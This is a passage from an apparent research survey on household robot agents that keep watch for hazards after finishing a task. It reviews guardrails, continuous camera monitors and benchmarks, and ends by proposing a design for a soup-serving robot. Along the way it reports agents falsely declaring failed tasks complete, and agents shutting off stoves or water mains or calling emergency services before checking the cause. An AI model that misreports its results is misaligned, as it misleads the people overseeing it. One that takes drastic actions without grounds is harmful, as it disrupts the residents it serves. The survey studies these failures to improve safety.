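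The loop has other gaps. While the agent is still working, it compares the current state of the world with the state expected after success, so a robot that had just lit the burner would find no soup on the table and adopt a new goal. The 2010 agent avoided this by storing the next state instead. Hatalis and colleagues also list explanation as a component of GDA, but their loop sets a new goal after a mismatch without first explaining the mismatch. The loop also never calls a language model. Elsewhere in the paper, the model judges how similar two cases are and adapts old solutions to new problems, which might let a stored case about a towel apply to a newspaper as well.

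Hatalis and colleagues did not test the loop. The evidence they cite for it is the game results of the 2010 agent, which did not use a language model.

### Expectations from the planner

A language model can write the expectations for its own plan. In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026), the model gives each step a condition that should be true afterwards. A separate program checks the condition instead of relying on the model's report. If the check fails, the agent makes a new plan for the same goal. The agent stays committed to the goal until the goal's own condition holds or it runs out of attempts, and then the loop ends.

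This agent answers questions and does not control a robot. With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, it answered 9.4% of 53 multi-step research questions correctly in a single pass. Its checks can miss wrong answers because most of its conditions have the form "this fact is known", which tests only whether the agent's memory contains an answer. For example, when asked how many thousands of hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of his pace and answered 0.00036. The correct answer was 17. A robot, by contrast, would have to test a condition such as on-table(bowl) with its camera.

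Robot agents often misjudge their own results, even when they have a camera. In *ICLWorld* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task done in 56% of its failed robot runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 24% of its failed runs and usually gave up instead. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Gemini 4 and DeepSeek each directed a simulated body to sit on a couch, declared that it was seated, and stopped. A hidden verifier marked both attempts as failed.

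The figures from Lyu and colleagues also indicate how reliable a model's claims of success are. Astra claimed success in 57 of its 75 attempts, and three of those claims were wrong. The other two models they tested claimed success 49 and 41 times, and about a quarter of those claims were wrong. If a robot starts its watch after a false claim that a bowl is on the table, it will be monitoring a goal that was never achieved.

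Agents that succeed stop almost at once. Chen and colleagues found that agents correctly reported success, on average, between 0.9 and 1.9 steps after reaching the goal, which leaves very little time to see anything go wrong afterward.

### Monitors that wait for the next action

Early language-model planners checked their plans while carrying them out. *Inner Monologue* (2022), from Google's robotics group, gave the model written reports of success and descriptions of the scene after each action. In *DoReMi* (2023), the model wrote constraints for each step, and a vision-language model checked them repeatedly during that step. A robot that dropped a box could therefore react before reaching its destination. Both systems stopped monitoring when the plan ended.

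Many later systems are guardrails, separate programs that can block or correct an agent's actions. *RoboSafe* (2025) deals with hazards that unfold over time. At the start of a task, a vision-language model reads the instruction and writes rules about the order and timing of actions. One type of rule, an obligation, requires a response within a certain number of steps, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on. Before each action, the guardrail compares the rules with the robot's recent actions. If the robot has missed an obligation, the guardrail inserts the missing action and returns to the original plan.

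*RoboSafe* reports tests of three agents running on GPT-4o. On long tasks with time-dependent hazards, the agents produced safe plans 10% of the time on their own and 36.7% of the time with the RoboSafe guardrail. With each of four rival guardrails, they did slightly worse than with none. On harmless tasks, RoboSafe reduced the success rate from about 96% to 89%.

The time windows are measured in steps, not seconds, so heating the soup for ten minutes counts the same as picking up a spoon. In the soup plan, three actions follow lighting the burner. If the model sets a short window, the guardrail will insert "turn off burner" while the plan is still running. If the model sets a five-step window, the plan will end before the deadline, and no later action will trigger a check.

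*SAFEMIND* (2025) uses similar time windows and checks the task, the plan and each action before the robot acts. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that responds after an incident. If an agent pours coffee over a television that is on, the pouring triggers a rule. The agent switches off the television and cleans up, and the system writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. But if a guest spilled the coffee, the agent would have taken no action that could trigger the rule.

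In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained small vision-language models as guardrails that judge whether a proposed action is risky, given one camera image. If it is, the guardrail names the type of risk and describes the hazard. To limit false alarms, the training data includes scenes labeled safe where a hazard is present but the action avoids it. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip away is safe. By the same logic, it is safe to put a bowl on the table while a burner is lit across the room. Because the guardrail assesses only the proposed action, it could judge this one correctly with the flame in full view, and the burner would stay on.

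Its accuracy is also limited. On 329 real-world images, the larger of the two models judged 54.3% correctly, compared with 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the same images. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly labelled 83.3% of the harmless scenes as risky.

For their planning test, Choi and colleagues used only the IS-Bench tasks with conditions that must be met before an action. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the guardrail would get a burner turned off after use. They also acknowledge that the guardrail could miss a lit stove outside the camera's view.

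After "done", the robot proposes no more actions, so a guardrail that checks only actions has nothing to check. It misses the lasting effects of earlier actions and anything that other people do. Tying checks to actions still makes sense if the aim is to stop the robot from causing harm, since a robot that does nothing causes no new harm.

Treating "done" as an action would partly fix this. RoboSafe could then refuse it while an obligation was still open, and EMBGuard could judge the proposed action "leave the stove unattended". Either change might catch the lit burner in situation A, but would not help with the towel in situation C, because the towel arrives after the last check.

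### Monitors that keep running

A large model may be too slow to watch a kitchen continuously. In *From Language to Action* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet completed every trial of two robot tasks but took 30 to 150 seconds to answer each request. A smaller model can watch the kitchen and call the large one when necessary.

*Learning to Live* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, describes such a system. Its small model, RoboBeats, examines one camera frame per second, both during and between tasks. The agent or a standing rule sets conditions in plain words, such as "someone opens a door", and RoboBeats scores each one from 0 to 1. A condition becomes active when its score reaches 0.5 and inactive when it drops below 0.3. The change can trigger a response or wake the larger model.

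Every condition starts out inactive, so if the robot registered "a burner is lit with no food on it" when this was already true, RoboBeats could report it immediately, unlike a monitor that only looks for changes.

RoboBeats also has a mode that detects any new event without a specific condition, but it would be less useful for the stove because its training labels exclude activities already under way when a clip begins and the mere end of an activity. The mode might miss a burner that was already lit or a cook who walked away from one.

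The two-billion-parameter version gave its first alert within two seconds of the right moment in 56% of cases on a public test, and the four-billion version did so in 64%. Without the special training, the same two-billion model scored 22.8%. Even the four-billion version mistimed or missed more than a third of the alerts. The tests covered everyday activities, not kitchen hazards. *Learning to Live* also includes a 24-hour case study, in which the system built a memory from recorded video and answered questions about the day. The robot didn't have to respond to anything while it was recording.

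Ordinary home devices can also monitor conditions. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of smart-home agents, one instruction is to adjust the lights and a screen once the kitchen has had no movement for fifteen minutes. The agent stores this as a rule triggered by a sensor reading. A similar rule could turn off an unattended stove without calling a language model, but someone would have to request it or the agent propose it.

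*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang et al., 2026) combines a robot with home devices in simulation. The agent has no task until an alert or a resident's message wakes it. It can then read sensors, look through cameras, move the robot and control appliances. In most tasks, the score depends on the state of the house when the agent stops. But in the tasks with a heating pan or a water leak, the simulation continues after the agent stops, so an agent that stops while the pan is still heating fails once the oil ignites.

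This test is close to the soup problem because it penalises an agent for leaving a hazard behind. It doesn't test whether the agent keeps watching, since the agent takes no further part once it stops. In 240 runs with six models, the agents failed 122 times, and 102 of those failures ended when the model chose to stop.

The agents also did badly when nothing sounded alarming. In one task, the agent is supposed to lock up the house when a resident leaves, and none of the six models did. Situation A may be difficult for the same reason, since finishing a meal doesn't set off an alarm.

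| System | What triggers a check | After the goal is met |
|---|---|---|
| Hatalis and colleagues' loop | a timer | checks stop, as written |
| Lawton and colleagues' agent | the end of a step or plan | checks stop |
| *RoboSafe*, *SAFEMIND* and Choi and colleagues' guardrail | a proposed action | checks stop |
| *AIR* | an action that matches a rule | checks stop |
| ElMallah and colleagues' agents | an alert or message, then the agent's own decisions | checks stop when the agent does |
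| Stored rules in *SMH-Bench* | the time or a sensor reading | can continue |
| RoboBeats in *Learning to Live* | each new camera frame | checks continue |

### Explaining the alert

Four HomeLoop tasks begin with the same smoke alarm. The cause may be a pan of oil about to ignite, a pan already on fire, a resident frying food or a faulty sensor. The right response depends on the cause, so the agent has to work out which it is, a step GDA calls explanation.

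Several of the models skipped this step. Astra, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and Luna 6 ordered the stove or water main off 40 times, 39 of them before looking at any image. Across all six models, the agents intervened in 34 of 36 runs with a real hazard, but also in 34 of 48 runs where the alarm was harmless or false. Only Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, passed when the resident was cooking. In a later test in eight other homes, it switched off the stove during cooking in seven.

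The agents had time to look before intervening, because the pan doesn't ignite until 170 seconds after the alarm. Sonnet 5 always captured an image before intervening, acted after a median of 23 seconds of simulated time, and passed the heating-pan task in both runs. The simulation pauses while a model is thinking. Counting Sonnet's thinking time would add roughly 40 seconds, which still leaves enough time.

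However, a camera image does not always lead to a good decision. Astra captured an image of a tipped watering can that explained the leak alarm, but still shut off the water main.

Waiting can also help identify the cause. In one variation, ElMallah and colleagues took away the robot, so the agent couldn't inspect the stove. It could still have turned the stove off and watched the smoke sensor, which clears if the pan was only overheating but not if it is on fire. Astra called the emergency services in both cases. A GDA agent could derive new expectations from each explanation and check which were met.

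To measure how much a correct explanation helps, Choi and colleagues gave planning models a guardrail's account of a hazard and compared the models' next action with the one people had chosen. The actions matched 90.4% of the time when the account was correct, 58.6% when it named the wrong hazard, and 28.4% when the type of risk was wrong as well.

### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

A model can identify a hazard and still not adopt the goal of dealing with it. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this gap with six kinds of hazard in simulated kitchens. In one version, a model had to say whether a scene contained a hazard. In the other, the same model had to choose the next action in a household task, such as washing a knife. The instructions allowed it to interrupt the task to remove a hazard and included an example of doing so.

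The table gives the percentage of hazards each model recognised when asked, followed by the percentage it acted on during a task. In some runs, the model received an accurate written description of the scene as well as the image.

| Model | All hazards, with description | Unattended stove, with description | Unattended stove, image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 / 60.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 29.4 |
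| Qwen3 VL 32B | 57.2 / 19.7 | 99.5 / 71.2 | 95.8 / 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 72B | 60.8 / 12.3 | 100 / 44.2 | 94.4 / 12.1 |

The stove was the easiest hazard when the models had a written description. With images alone, they still almost always recognised it when asked, but they seldom turned it off during a task. Gemini's figures come from only 100 examples, so its results for individual hazards are rough.

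Torres-Fonseca and colleagues think the models prioritize the task over hazards. Qwen3 VL 32B chose the right action 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard, so it could plan. When they had a separate copy of the model judge the scene and pass its findings to the planner, the share of hazards that Qwen3 VL 32B acted on rose from 19.7% to 32.5%. For misused appliances, such as a microwave with metal inside, the share rose from 0.7% to 71.1%, but for the stove it fell from 71.2% to 43.7%.

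The main weakness is therefore in goal formulation, not in knowledge of hazards. A robot shouldn't depend on its planner to notice the burner while the planner is working on the soup. A separate model call can check for hazards, and an ordinary program can add any it finds to the goal agenda, where the planner has to deal with them.

The end of a task may be the best time to ask a model whether it sees a hazard, because no other goal is then competing for its attention. SafetyALFRED doesn't test this, since every hazard in it appears during a task. Asking also leads to false alarms. Nearly all the models reported a hazard more than half the time in scenes where the researchers had added none.

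### A design for the soup robot

Parts of these systems could be combined into a robot that finishes its task properly and then keeps watch:

1. When the planner calls "done", the robot checks the goal facts with its camera. A program then goes through the record of actions and lists every effect that no later action has undone.
2. A separate call to the language model, with no task in the prompt, asks which of these effects could cause harm if the robot left them as they are, and why.
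3. The planner adds a finishing step for each harmful effect it can remove. The robot carries out these steps and looks at the results.
4. The robot inspects the whole kitchen once. The model then writes a watch list of what could still go wrong, with a permitted response and an end point for each entry.
5. The planner stops. A small model like RoboBeats compares the watch list with the camera images, and a timer prompts an occasional full check. When either one wakes the language model, it has to look and name a likely cause before it chooses a goal.

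For the soup plan, step 1 produces the robot's informed expectations, which are lit(burner), hot(soup), in(soup,bowl) and on-table(bowl). Here the robot questions these facts instead of trying to restore them, so it turns the burner off. The same step would reveal a refrigerator door that the robot had opened and not closed.

The watch list could be short:

| Condition | Permitted response | When the watch ends |
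|---|---|---|
| the bowl has fallen or spilled | ask the guest, then clean up if they agree | the guest has finished eating |
| something flammable is touching a lit or hot burner | turn off the burner, then tell the guest | every burner is off and cool |

When the language model is activated, it should receive the image as well as a written description. Accurate descriptions helped the models in SafetyALFRED, but a description can omit important details. HomeLoop's automatic labels named objects and people's postures but not flames or smoke. When ElMallah and colleagues gave the agents only these labels, Astra passed 9 of 20 tasks instead of 12, and Gemma passed 8 instead of 11.

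The timer is necessary because RoboBeats reports a condition when it becomes active and does not repeat the report while the condition stays active. If the language model mistook the towel for a heatproof mat and went back to sleep, only the timer would wake it to check again.

In **situation A**, the burner appears on the list in step 1, the model marks it as a hazard, and the robot turns it off. The evidence is strongest for this situation. Models in SafetyALFRED recognised an unattended stove almost every time when asked, and RoboSafe can insert a missing finishing step during a plan. But none of these studies tests a review of lasting effects at the moment of completion.

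**Situation B.** The small model detects that the bowl has left the table, and the language model checks whether it fell or the guest picked it up. RoboBeats has tracked visible conditions such as a door opening. It is less certain that the language model will choose the right response, because the agents in HomeLoop often acted before identifying the cause. The robot is limited to asking a question, so a mistake would only interrupt the meal.

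**Situation C.** Keeping watch matters most here if another pot still needs the flame. The small model then has to detect the towel and wake the language model in time. Astra, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and Sonnet 5 all dealt with the heating pan in both of their runs after a smoke alarm woke them, which suggests that a model can respond well once it has been woken. The studies above don't test whether a camera-based monitor would detect a towel before any smoke appeared.

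In **Situation D**, the soup's temperature isn't on the watch list, so cooling doesn't trigger a check. The timer will still trigger a full check occasionally, and a model that tends to over-report problems might then suggest reheating the soup. The list of permitted responses should prevent the robot from doing so.

No test has yet covered the whole sequence, in which an agent correctly reports that it is done, waits through a quiet period, and then responds sensibly to a change. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) points out that most tests reset the robot after each task, so a high success rate doesn't show that the robot could carry on afterwards. HomeLoop could support such a test with some changes. Its scenario files already include a timeline of events, so a researcher could have a simulated guest drop a towel on the burner ten minutes after the agent finishes serving the soup, but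 the simulator would have to let the agent wake up again.
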